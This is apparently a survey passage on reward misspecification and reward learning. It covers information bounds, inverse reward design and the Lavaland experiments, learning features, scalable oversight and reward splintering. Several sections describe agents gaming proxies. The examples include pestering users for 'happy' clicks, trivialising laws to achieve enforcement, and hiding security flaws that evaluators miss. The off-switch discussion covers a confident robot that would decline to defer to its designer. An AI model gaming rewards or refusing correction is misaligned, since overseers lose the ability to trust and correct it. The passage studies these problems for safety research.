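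The assumption means that an agent can learn nothing about one outcome from another. An agent that learns a blackout on Monday is bad learns nothing about an otherwise identical blackout on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and allow an extreme form of generalisation in Theorem 2. The theorem assumes that outcomes fall into known groups, and that the true reward is constant within each group and independent between groups. The bound has the same form, but p is now the highest average attainability of any group, where a policy attains a group by producing any outcome in it.

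A group of outcomes is at least as attainable as any of its members, and may be much more attainable. Marklund and colleagues argue that this makes little difference in practice. They assume that each policy leads to one certain outcome and that similar outcomes are equally attainable, so the agent can attain either every outcome in a group or none of them. The group is then as attainable as any single outcome in it.

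The argument depends heavily on that last assumption. Suppose each outcome in a group of a million has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If either all of them are attainable or none are, the bound stays at 2.33 million bits. But if their chances are independent, the agent can attain at least one of them 63% of the time, and the bound falls below four bits.

Outcomes that differ only in small details probably face the same obstacles, as the first case requires. A broad group of outcomes, such as "people are unharmed", is more like the second case. A storm or a broken turbine may rule out one way of keeping people unharmed, but seldom all of them, and leaving the grid alone would often be enough. If some such group is almost always attainable, Theorem 2 no longer requires an enormous amount of information.

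A short reward could still be unsafe. Four bits is only a lower bound, so a safe reward may need more, and few designers are indifferent between all the outcomes in which people are unharmed. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows the groups. An agent that can tell which possible futures leave people unharmed, including futures unlike anything in its training, already has a good deal of information about the objective. The mutual information does not count this knowledge because the agent starts with it in the model.

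### What training text already supplies

Language models may acquire much of this knowledge before they receive any reward. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured how much information it takes to adapt a trained model to a task. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. If the program may use a model's weights, it can be shorter, and the reduction in length is the information the model contains about the task.

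No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so they looked for short ones, whose lengths are upper limits on the shortest length. Some programs fine-tuned the model on a small, compressed set of examples. Others added a few trained weights or supplied a compressed prompt. The measured length included the script and its data, but not standard software libraries or the search that produced the program.

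The tasks were mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions, and the models had between 3 and 32 billion parameters. On some tasks, programs as short as 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) were enough for strong performance. Models with only pre-training, the first stage of learning from text, typically needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best scores. After post-training, the later stage in which developers train a model for use, much shorter programs reached the same performance.

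These amounts are similar in size to the smallest bounds in the table, but they measure something different. The 151 kilobytes are what a designer adds to a model that already contains far more information. The mutual information in Theorem 1 includes all the information the proxy carries about the true reward, from any source. If a proxy draws on a model trained on millions of descriptions of what people want, that text contributes to the total, and the designer's contribution could be small. The text would also violate the assumption that rewards are independent, because people describe what they want in general terms that cover many outcomes.

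Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured average scores on ordinary tasks, so their experiments do not show whether a short addition produces a reward that a strong optimiser can safely maximise. A program that answers 90% of mathematical problems correctly is useful when nobody is searching for the problems it gets wrong, but a capable agent that maximises a proxy searches for the proxy's errors whenever they raise the score. The shortest programs also relied on post-training, so their length does not include the task-relevant information that post-training had already supplied.

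### Limited optimisation with a weak proxy

A reward with too little information to be safe when fully optimised can still be useful to an agent that optimises it gently. In the grid example, suppose the proxy gives a score of 1 to the safe outcome and 49 of the disasters, and 0 to the other 50 disasters. Within each half, the scores also differ by arbitrary amounts of less than 0.01. The proxy contains one bit of information about which outcome is safe.

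Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that starts from a uniform choice among the best uninformed policies, which here means all 1,000, and pays a KL penalty for departing from it. This agent chooses each policy with a probability proportional to

e^(λ × expected proxy reward),

where λ is the strength of optimisation. The results for the grid are:

| Strength of optimisation | Chance of a safe outcome |
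|---|---|
| λ = 0 (random choice of policy) | 90% |
| λ = 5 | 95% |
| No limit | 2% |

At λ = 5, the agent almost never chooses the 50 disasters with a score of 0, and the arbitrary differences between the rest hardly affect its choice. An agent without a limit picks whichever of the 50 high-scoring outcomes has the largest arbitrary bonus.

Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, covers environments with finitely many policies and outcomes. For any number of bits above zero, some proxy with at most that much information lets the agent do better than V₀ at some strength λ. The theorem requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value.

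The proof uses a reward made by multiplying the true reward by a small number η and adding random noise. Making η smaller brings the information this reward conveys arbitrarily close to zero. As λ rises from zero, the agent's expected true reward initially increases at a rate of η times the average variance in true value between the policies. This rate is positive, so some small amount of optimisation must help.

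The theorem does not establish how much the agent gains or which λ to use, and its proof constructs the proxy from the true reward, which designers do not have. Marklund and colleagues note that early stopping and penalties for leaving a reference policy, the usual ways to limit optimisation, also reduce the value an AI system can produce, so they look for an alternative.

### Learning preferences as the agent goes

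They favor continuing to update the reward while the agent works. They expect this to reduce how much information the original reward must convey, because the designer can respond to what the agent does, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and the environment may contain evidence about what the designer wants.

In the simple case from the proof, the proxy needed at least 2.33 million bits because the designer had to prepare for a million groups of outcomes, only one of which would turn out to be attainable. Once the agent knows which group that is, information about the others is useless. If it then proposed attainable outcomes one by one and asked whether each was safe, it would need about a hundred questions on average to find a safe one.

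Evidence from the environment could also help. If an agent noticed that 901 of its 1,000 policies led to the same outcome, it might infer that people had arranged the grid to be hard to disrupt and that this outcome was probably the safe one. This inference would not help an agent maximize a fixed reward.

The saving depends on conditions assumed in the simple case. The agent must ask before doing anything irreversible, and must describe the outcomes accurately. The designer must be able to recognise a disaster from a description, which would be difficult if the description were terabytes of logs from a simulator that the agent had altered. Marklund and colleagues leave the analysis of continual updating to future work, so they have not shown when it prevents a catastrophe.

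They also note that developers often stop training early and deploy a model with fixed weights, which does not explicitly optimise any reward as it runs. The model may still behave as if it did, and they call the safety of such systems an open problem. This caution is in tension with their broader statement that the results apply to any objective that today's industrial methods produce. The theorems cover an agent that fully maximises its reward, in a world where the independence assumptions hold.

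### Agreement on many objectives

Questions and answers need bits too. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) studies how many bits are needed when people and AI systems can talk back and forth for as long as they like.

There are N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective is a function that gives every state of the world a value between 0 and 1. Each agent starts with its own probabilities for the states and can tell only some states apart. The agents take turns sending messages, such as their current estimates of an objective's value, and each uses what it hears to rule out states. They reach agreement when, for every objective, the estimates of any two agents differ by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ.

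Nayebi's main results are below, with constant factors omitted. D is now the number of states, and ν measures how far apart the agents' initial probabilities are.

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Any method of communication | At least MN² log(1/ε) bits in the worst case |
| Agents first reach common probabilities, and each bit shifts beliefs only gradually | At least MN²[Dν + log(1/ε)] bits in the worst case |
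| Nayebi's own procedure, with unlimited computation | At most MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages |
| Agents that estimate one another's beliefs by a particular sampling method | At least 1/ν samples in the worst case |

The first bound reflects the fact that stating a number between 0 and 1 to within ε takes about log₂(1/ε) bits, and the total grows with the number of objectives and the number of pairs of agents. For one person and one AI system with a tolerance of 0.01, the expression comes to 133 for five objectives and about 27 million for a million objectives. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that designers should look for a small set of objectives that people can agree on.

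This conclusion follows only if human values consist of a vast number of separate objectives. The bound is a worst case, so some objectives and initial beliefs require this much communication. The agents might need far fewer bits if they began with nearly the same beliefs, or if a few principles determined most of the million objectives. Two agents who start with identical beliefs and information agree without exchanging any messages, even if both are wrong about what people want.

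The agents are otherwise idealised in that they reason perfectly, cooperate fully and hear every message without error. Nayebi chose these assumptions to make the lower bounds conservative, since real people and machines should find agreement harder. This is a good reason to take the bounds seriously where the worst case applies, but it does not show that the worst case is typical.

The number of states may matter more than the number of objectives. With a million states and ν = 0.1, the term Dν is 100,000, far more than the 6.6 bits for a tolerance of 0.01. Nayebi describes the second lower bound as close to what the procedure achieves, apart from the term M³N⁷/(ε²δ²). For two agents with five objectives and ε = δ = 0.1, that term is 160 million, and it exceeds the term with D until there are more than eight million states.

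Nayebi calculates that agents with limited computing power could need more steps than there are atoms in the universe, even with only two agents, one objective and a loose tolerance. This figure is an upper bound for one procedure, which also requires the agents to be hard to distinguish from perfect reasoners. Another procedure might be much faster.

The sampling result is more relevant to safety. If two agents disagree only about a hazard that occurs once in a million cases, they may need on the order of a million samples to discover it. Nayebi infers that reward hacking is inevitable in large environments, and recommends concentrating tests on the situations where errors would do the most harm. The recommendation is sensible, but the inference is incomplete, because Nayebi's agents estimate values and do not act on them. A missed hazard becomes reward hacking only if an agent has a reason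 to seek it out, as the grid agent did when looser safety limits improved its score.

Marklund and colleagues' bound applies to a single message sent before the designer knows what will be attainable, and a conversation could need far fewer bits. Nayebi's first bound also applies to conversations, but with only a few objectives it grows slowly enough that it does not rule out an agent that asks a few hundred well-chosen questions.

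## Treating the proxy as evidence about the true reward

An agent can ask well-chosen questions only if it knows what it is unsure about. If it takes its proxy as the definition of its goal, it has no uncertainty about the goal to resolve. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) have the agent treat the proxy as an observation about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the environment the designer had in mind. This gives the agent a posterior, a probability distribution over the possible true rewards given the proxy.

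People interpret speech in much the same way. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. The agent similarly considers which other proxies the designer could have written.

### From a proxy to a posterior

The method assumes that a designer is likelier to choose a proxy the better the resulting behaviour scores on the true reward in the development environment, where the designer builds and tests the agent. The reward is a weighted sum of features, with true weights w. Let φ(p) be the expected feature totals of the behaviour that proxy p produces in the development environment. The probability that the designer writes p is then

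P(p | w) = exp(β w·φ(p)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(β w·φ(q)).

The sum runs over every proxy q that the designer could have written. The number β measures how reliable the designer is. At β = 0 the designer picks proxies at random, and as β grows the designer almost always picks one of the best. Bayes' rule turns this into the posterior:

P(w | p) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ(p)) / Z(w).

Suppose a robot carries parcels across a yard, and every cell it enters costs 1. The development yard offers a short route of four cells, two of them grass, and a long route of six dirt cells. The designer may not mind grass (an extra weight of 0) or may dislike it (−3), and the robot considers these equally likely. The designer writes a proxy with a weight of −3 for grass, which sends the robot along the long route. If half of the available proxies lead to each route and β is 1, the numbers are:

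| True weight of grass | True reward, short route | True reward, long route | Chance of a proxy that leads to the long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −6 | 12% |
| −3 | −10 | −6 | 98% |

The robot's probability that the designer dislikes grass is therefore 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.12), or 89%. With β = 2, it rises to 98%.

All of this information comes from the normalising term Z. The long route contains no grass, so its true reward is −6 and the numerator is the same under both weights. But a designer who did not mind grass could have got −4 with a different proxy, so they would have been less likely to choose this one. Z also stops the posterior from favouring rewards merely because they raise the score of every route.

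A realistic problem has far too many proxies to sum over, and the agent must solve a planning problem to find the behaviour each one produces. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first samples a limited number of proxies, computes the behaviour for each once, and adds the behaviour that is best for the candidate weights w, because the largest term usually dominates a sum of exponentials. The second sums over all possible trajectories instead of proxies. This amounts to pretending that the designer demonstrated the proxy's behaviour β times, then running inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method for inferring a reward from demonstrations.

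### Terrain that the development yard lacks

Suppose the robot's sensors can also detect red terrain, which the designer never considered. The robot gives equal prior probability to three possible weights per red cell: −10 (it is lava), 0 (it is painted dirt) and +10 (it is something valuable). The development yard has no red terrain for either route to cross, so this weight changes neither the numerator nor Z. Its posterior is therefore the same as its prior, one third for each value.

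The designer's proxy gave red terrain a weight of 0, so a robot that took the proxy literally would treat red cells as ordinary dirt. Under inverse reward design, the 0 carries no information about the true reward, because any other weight would have produced the same behaviour during development.

The same rule also discards information that the designer meant to give. If the designer had deliberately written −10 for lava but had not put any in the development yard, the robot would have reached the same posterior. A designer who wants the robot to learn about a hazard has to include it in the development environment.

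### Why the average reward is not enough

Knowing that it is unsure about red terrain does not by itself make the robot careful. When rewards are linear in the features, the expected reward of a trajectory ξ under the posterior is

E[w·φ(ξ)] = E[w]·φ(ξ).

An agent that maximises expected reward therefore behaves exactly like one that maximises a single reward with the average weights. Suppose the robot is deployed in a new yard, with a direct route of four cells, two of them red, and a detour of eight dirt cells:

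| Route | Red is −10 | Red is 0 | Red is +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −24 | −4 | 16 | −4 | −24 |
| Detour | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

The average weight of a red cell is 0, the same as in the proxy, so the robot takes the direct route and drives into the lava a third of the time. Hadfield-Menell argues that the theorem he and Zhuang proved about incomplete proxies doesn't apply to a distribution over a larger set of features. But if the agent acts on an average that gives an omitted attribute no weight, the theorem's assumptions hold again. The distribution helps only if the agent is averse to risk or can learn more about the reward.

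### Planning for the worst case

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues choose a risk-averse planner. It samples a set of weights from the posterior and searches for the trajectory with the highest worst-case reward across the set. In the new yard, the worst-case reward is −8 for the detour and −24 for the alternative, so the planner takes the detour.

The planner's caution depends on how many samples it draws. With three samples, there is a 30% chance that none gives red terrain a weight of −10, compared with 0.03% for 20 samples. The planner can look for the worst case once for the whole trajectory or separately at each step. Looking at each step is more pessimistic because it can use different weights at different steps, and it was considerably more reliable in a preliminary comparison. This is probably because it needs only one sample that is pessimistic about each terrain, while looking once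 for the whole trajectory needs a single sample that is pessimistic about all of them.

A less obvious difficulty with worst-case planning is that the robot's choice can depend on where each feature's zero point is set. Suppose the robot's software counts red cells relative to the direct route, giving the direct route 0 and the detour −2. The direct route is now worth −4 whatever red terrain is. The detour is worth −8 plus 20, 0 or −20, depending on what red terrain is, so its worst case is −28. The robot now takes the direct route, although nothing in the yard has changed. Maximising the average avoids this problem because shifting a feature's zero point changes every route's average by the same amount.

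The remedy is to compare each trajectory with a common reference before looking for the worst case. *Inverse Reward Design* tests three references: the initial state, the average features of the proxy's behaviour during development, and a measure of how much reward is available across all trajectories. The average features did best in the preliminary comparison, probably because the test maps resembled the development map and usually contained a familiar kind of path. When the initial state is the reference, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is.

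A cautious robot also misses good things that it fails to recognise. If the red cells hold gold, the robot loses 24 units of reward by taking the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. How much reward the robot could lose this way depends on its prior. If the worst possible value of a red cell is −10, the robot would accept a detour of up to 23 cells to avoid two of them. If the worst value is −1,000, it would accept a detour of about 2,000 cells. The proxy doesn't help the robot choose between these priors.

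### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps in which a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The development map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers recorded how often the robot's path touched lava, and compared literal robots, which maximised the proxy, with robots that combined the posterior with worst-case planning. There were four versions of the task:

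| Version | What the robot could sense | What went wrong with the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | A separate feature for each terrain, including lava | The development map had no lava, so the weight on lava was arbitrary |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors that always agreed during development | Lava looked like the target to one sensor and grass to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, with a different distribution for each terrain | A linear formula fitted to 1,000 samples of familiar terrain gave lava an arbitrary score |
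| Classifier | The output of a program that labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target | The program gave lava one of the three familiar labels |

In the first two versions, the robots that used the posterior touched lava much less often than those that took the reward literally. In the second version, a reward based on either sensor would have produced the same behaviour during development, so the robot could not tell which sensor the designer cared about. It headed for a target that both sensors recognised.

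The results for raw observations were similar, even though no feature stood for lava. Lava produced unfamiliar combinations of numbers, and different rewards in the posterior gave them different scores. All the methods did worse with the classifier, which on most maps was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as the target. A cell labeled this way no longer looked unfamiliar.

The experiments show that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but they do not test how people write rewards. The researchers chose the proxies at random in the first two versions and fixed them by hand in the others. They also picked the planner by comparing several versions of it on the first two tasks before the main experiment, which may have inflated the results on those tasks. Lava covered only a twentieth of each map, so avoiding it usually required at most a small detour.

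### Asking before acting

A robot that can ask about red terrain does not need to be averse to risk. If the designer always answers correctly, the robot takes the detour when red terrain is lava and the direct route otherwise. Its average reward is then (−8 − 4 + 16) / 3, or 1.3, compared with −4 for going straight ahead. Asking raises the average reward by 5.3, so the robot would still benefit from asking if it had to wait up to five steps for an answer. The reduction to average weights applies only once the robot has nothing more to learn.

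Hadfield-Menell uses this to explain why an uncertain agent would accept supervision. In the model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait, which gives a person the chance to switch it off. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether its plan is good or bad.

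But people make mistakes. Suppose the robot proposes the direct route, and the designer makes the wrong decision with the same probability whatever the red terrain turns out to be. Waiting for the designer is then better only if this probability is below 36%. The threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident that it knows what the person wants. A completely certain robot would expect to do worse by deferring to anyone who ever made a mistake. Sometimes a robot is right not to defer, as in Hadfield-Menell's example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. But a robot that is certain and wrong would ignore its designer for the same reason.

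Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be essential to the method. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) takes a related approach without probabilities. It keeps the whole region of linear weights that fit what the designer has indicated so far, and narrows it by asking the designer to choose between options.

### One proxy for each environment

A designer can also give the agent more evidence by writing more proxies. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, start from a common frustration. Designers adjust a reward until the robot behaves well in one test environment, find that the change has spoiled its behaviour in another, and go round again. Ratner and colleagues let the designer write a separate proxy for each environment and leave it to the robot to reconcile them. If the proxies depend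 only on the true reward and their own environments, the posterior is proportional to

P(w) · P(p₁ | w, M₁) · P(p₂ | w, M₂) · …,

where pᵢ is the proxy for environment Mᵢ.

In the parcel example, the designer could add the yard with the red cells as a second development environment. If a third of the proxies lead to the detour there, and the designer writes one of them, the probability that red terrain is lava rises from 33% to 99%.

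Ratner and colleagues ran two main experiments with people recruited online. In the first, 30 participants set the weights of five terrains with sliders, either for five maps one at a time or for all five at once. In the second, 60 participants set four weights for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Participants saw the path their weights were supposed to produce, so the researchers could measure regret, which is the true reward lost by following the inferred reward in new environments.

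Averaged over the two experiments, designing the proxies separately took 51% less time and led to 70% less regret, and participants rated it 85% easier. When the researchers applied the same inference to the single reward participants had written for all the maps together, regret fell but stayed significantly higher than with separate proxies, so dividing the task also helped.

Ratner and colleagues point out that the robots in these experiments planned with the average weights and ignored the remaining uncertainty. The robots therefore did better because additional evidence improved those averages, not because they acted cautiously.

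In follow-up experiments, separate design had smaller benefits, reducing time by about 26% and regret by about 44%. It helped most clearly when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. With only two terrains per map, the choices were easy under either method, and with all five, each map was as hard as the full problem. The reduction in time was significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine. Maps on which only a narrow range of weights produced the correct path took longer to design for, but they led to lower regret because they provided more information about the true weights.

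Hadfield-Menell argues that rewards are a convenient way to give a robot instructions, even if the robot will not maximise them. People cannot steer a seven-jointed arm by controlling each motor, but they can set the reward with four sliders and watch the result. Every setting also produces behaviour that is optimal for some objective, so the robot can always interpret it.

### How experts actually write rewards

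Participants who are shown the right path don't have to decide what good behaviour looks like, which is one of the hardest parts of reward design. Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to write a reward for a version of Singh and colleagues' hungry and thirsty animal. Each person had to choose four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, so that the animal would spend as many steps as possible without hunger. The first 12 people used a grid of 36 squares, and the other 18 used an easier grid of 16.

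Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. Booth and colleagues take this as support for inverse reward design, since a reward that works in some environments and fails in others is better treated as evidence about the true reward than as a definition of it.

Their other findings are harder to reconcile with its model of the designer. Most of the experts (83%) chose reward values by judging how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One expert gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The ranking is sensible, but the animal earns the most total reward by standing at the water and drinking forever.

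An agent using inverse reward design would interpret this reward by the behaviour it produces. It would find that the animal never leaves the water and infer that this is probably what the expert wanted. Setting β higher, to represent more trust in the expert, would only make the agent more confident in its mistake. An agent that knew how people tend to choose these numbers could recover the intended ranking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes simple, independent errors, and Booth and colleagues suggest extending it to cover systematic errors.

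The method also requires information about how the designer expected the agent to learn. Of the 22 experts who tried several rewards and settled on one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard learning algorithms. An agent that assumes perfect planning could mistake this overfitting to an algorithm for a preference.

### When two rewards conflict

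Multiplying probabilities works well when the sources of evidence agree. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) consider sources that conflict. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may say this only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily and give in at weak moments. At least one method of inferring her preferences has gone wrong, and the agent doesn't know which.

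Suppose two proxies for the first parcel yard conflict, with one leading to the short route and the other to the long one. If the designer does not mind grass, the long-route proxy was a mistake that lowered the true reward by 2, and if the designer dislikes grass, the short-route proxy was a mistake that lowered it by 4. The smaller mistake is more likely, so with β = 1 the robot assigns a probability of 86% to the designer not minding grass. With β = 3, the probability is 99.8%. The robot becomes nearly certain because it trusts both proxies even though they contradict each other.

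Krasheninnikov and colleagues would prefer the agent to become less certain in such cases. Their method, multitask inverse reward design, builds a distribution as follows:

1. Choose a proportion b between 0 and 1 at random.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories, a share b of them from an agent that follows the first reward and the rest from an agent that follows the second.
3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find one reward that explains the whole set.
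4. Repeat with new values of b to collect many rewards.

Each of these rewards provably produces feature totals that are a weighted average of those produced by the original two. An agent that acts on any reward in the distribution therefore earns at least as much true reward as it would by acting on the worse of the two originals. This guarantee is modest, because if both originals lead the agent into lava, the others do too.

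The method keeps any behaviour on which the two sources agree, which helps only if they agree for good reason. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this with a simulated cook, who can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast. One reward gives 3 for cake, the other gives 3 for toast, and both give 1 for pasta. The cook plans with a penalty for any step that would make some reward in the distribution harder to achieve later, so when it is uncertain about the reward, it keeps its options open.

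When the two rewards were added together, the cook went straight to making cake or toast. With the new method, it made dough and stopped, because cake and toast both need dough and neither original reward would lead to pasta. A variant can take the weight for each food from either source, so its possible rewards include one that gives 0 for cake, 0 for toast and 1 for pasta. With this variant, the cook left the flour unused. Which response is better depends on how the sources went wrong. A broader distribution over rewards allows for more kinds of error but gives the agent less guidance.

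### When none of the possible rewards is right

All of these methods choose among rewards that the agent can represent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that theirs cannot be expected to work unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward. In their example, a robot senses terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue. The target is yellow, which is red plus green, while grass is green and lava is red. If the reward is a weighted sum of the three colours, the value of the target must equal the value of grass plus the value of lava. If the designer values the target at 1 and grass at −0.2, the robot therefore infers that lava is worth 1.2. Worst-case planning does not help, because every reward the robot can represent that fits those two values makes lava better than the target.

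A missing feature can also lead the agent to draw wrong conclusions about the other features. Suppose the designer in the parcel example prefers the long route because the short one passes a window where a baby sleeps. The robot has no feature for noise, so it assigns an 89% probability to the designer disliking grass. In the next yard, it will avoid the lawn and may drive past a similar window.

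*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) criticizes inverse reward design and similar methods for using human input to decide which of their hypotheses is correct without checking whether any of them is. More input of the same kind may make the agent more confident in a wrong answer, and a confident agent has little reason to ask questions or accept correction.

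*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies robots that learn from being pushed. A person who wants a robot arm to keep further away may push it back, but if the arm has no feature for its distance from the person, it attributes the push to something else and changes its objective in a way nobody intended. Bobu and colleagues propose that the robot estimate how well its existing features explain a push, and learn less when they explain it poorly. In a study with people and a real robot arm, this reduced unintended learning. To keep its distance, the robot would still have to learn the missing feature.

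## Giving the agent a larger set of features

If a robot's existing features cannot explain a person's push, the robot can tell that a feature is missing but not which one. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks the person to teach it the missing feature directly.

### Teaching one feature at a time

In their example, a robot arm carries a cup over a laptop, and a person pushes the arm away from the laptop in case the cup spills. If the robot's features don't explain the push well enough, the robot asks for feature traces, which are movements that start where the missing feature is strong and end where it is weak. To teach closeness to the laptop, the person places the arm above the laptop and moves it away, several times in different directions.

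A neural network then learns to score every state between 0 and 1 on the new feature. Because the feature should fall steadily along a trace, each state should score higher than every later one, so a trace of 39 states, the average length in the experts' data, gives 741 comparisons. The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of 0, then uses the original push to adjust the weight.

The usual alternative is to demonstrate the whole task, but the demonstrations then have to convey both what matters and how much it matters. Bobu and colleagues compared the two approaches on three tasks, each with one missing feature. For every amount of data, up to ten traces or demonstrations, the rewards learned from traces were closer to the true reward than those learned from demonstrations. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) combines the approaches by having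 a person teach each feature separately and then demonstrate the task.

In a user study, 12 people with technical backgrounds taught a simulated arm three features, using ten traces per feature. Their features were much closer in accuracy to experts' features than to an untrained network's. The difference from the experts was not statistically significant, though a study this small could easily miss a real difference. Rewards built on the participants' features were more accurate than rewards learned from expert demonstrations, although experts supplied the pushes that set the weights.

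The researchers told participants which feature to teach, so the study did not test whether people can work out what a robot is missing. For example, the designer who wanted the parcel robot to avoid waking a baby might instead teach it to keep away from the window. The robot would then avoid the window even when the baby was out, and drive noisily past the baby anywhere else. Bobu and colleagues add that people may not know how to demonstrate an abstract feature, such as comfort. They also had to give the network either positions or orientations, depending on the feature, because it picked up accidental correlations when given both.

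### What the evaluator noticed

The agent may already have the right feature while the person judging its behaviour fails to notice it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting feedback in light of what the evaluator believed had happened. If fᵢ is the actual strength of feature i, bᵢ the strength the evaluator believes it has, and wᵢ its weight, then

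true score = Σ wᵢfᵢ, and evaluator's score = Σ wᵢbᵢ.

A belief model specifies the features, their actual and believed strengths, and any restrictions on the weights. It is complete if any two sets of weights that predict the same feedback also give every possible behaviour the same true score. The feedback then determines the true score of every possible behaviour.

A simplified version of one of their examples has two features. Working code is worth 2, and a security flaw is worth −10:

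| Program | Security flaw | Evaluator notices it | Evaluator's score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | – | 2 | 2 |
| B | Yes | No | 2 | −8 |
| C | Yes | Yes | −8 | −8 |

If the evaluator sees only A and B, the feedback is the same whatever weight a flaw has, and even a reward that gives flaws a positive weight fits it perfectly. Adding C makes the model complete. The weight of a flaw must then be −8 − 2 = −10, so the agent can correct B's score to −8. A learner that assumed the evaluator saw everything would take 2 and −8 as accurate scores for two flawed programs. A least-squares fit would then give the flaw a weight of −5, half the true penalty.

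Lang and Forré prove that a model is complete if the actual features of each possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believed were present in the examples. When the weights are unrestricted, this condition is also necessary. The evaluator can therefore misjudge some examples, but must sometimes notice each feature that matters. The agent must also know which examples the evaluator misjudged.

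A designer is unlikely to know all the features an evaluator has in mind, so Lang and Forré ask when a different set can substitute for them. One belief model covers another if, for every set of weights allowed in the other, it has weights that give the same true scores and the same feedback. This holds whenever a single linear translation turns the substitute features into the evaluator's, for both actual and believed strengths. The designer doesn't need to know the translation, as long as one exists.

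The robot that sensed terrain only as red, green and blue fails this test because no linear translation of those colours responds to its yellow target without also responding to lava or grass. A fourth feature that responded only when red and green were both present would solve the problem.

If a covering model is also complete, any weights that reproduce the evaluator's feedback also give the true scores. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal features of a large AI model. They cite sparse autoencoders, which translate a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, as evidence that this activity represents many human concepts linearly. This makes it plausible that the learned features include many of the ones people care about, but does not show that they include all of them. The evidence also comes only from concepts that researchers could recognise.

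The agent would also need a version of the model that detects only what the evaluator would notice. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier and less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal and have not tested it.

A larger set of features is more likely to contain the right one, but it also makes completeness harder to achieve. Lang and Forré prove that a covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers. With 10,000 independent features and unrestricted weights, the agent would need at least 10,000 scored examples to determine the weights, even if the evaluator's scores were always consistent.

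### When features come apart

Stuart Armstrong's essay *Reward splintering for AI design* considers what an agent should do when features that always occurred together in training, like the two sensors in Lavaland, later stop occurring together. Armstrong argues that a word like "happiness" labels a bundle of features that usually go together, including a feeling, certain brain chemicals, smiles, and survey answers.

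In Armstrong's main example, people finish a conversation with an AI system and click to say whether they are happy with it. The system learns to increase these clicks, and later discovers that people who click "happy" also smile. This doesn't matter until the two come apart, for instance because a smiling person leaves before the survey or a bored one clicks at random. Suppose the system then has three policies:

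| Policy | Happy clicks | Smiles |
|---|---|---|
| Pester people until they click | 1 | 0.1 |
| Entertain people and skip the survey | 0 | 1 |
| Help people, then offer the survey | 0.8 | 0.8 |

To detect the problem, Armstrong would have the agent keep every simple reward that fits its training data and compare the result of maximising each one separately with the result of the best single policy for a mixture of them. Maximising clicks and smiles separately gives 1 each, so the average is 1, while the best single policy for an equal mixture of the two gives 0.8. The gap of 0.2 shows that maximising each candidate reward now requires different behaviour. If the gap is large enough, the agent stops relying on any one of them.

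Armstrong suggests that the agent can become cautious, for example by maximising a smooth version of the smaller score, which here favours helping people. It can also ask for more information, choosing questions that distinguish between rewards that fit the data well but are hard to satisfy together. For instance, asking about someone who clicks without smiling would be more useful than asking about someone who does both.

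More knowledge does not always divide the reward further. An AI system that works as both a police officer and a social worker might learn to enforce the law and to make people happy, then meet a case where the two goals conflict. It could resolve the conflict by discovering that its programmers approve of both and treating their approval as the more general goal. But their approval is also a proxy, and an agent can gain it in ways they would regret.

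The agent's own power can also break the connection between features. Laws are fixed in the police officer's training data, but a powerful system might be able to change them, and could then achieve perfect enforcement by making the law trivial. Armstrong recommends extra caution when the agent itself breaks the connection.

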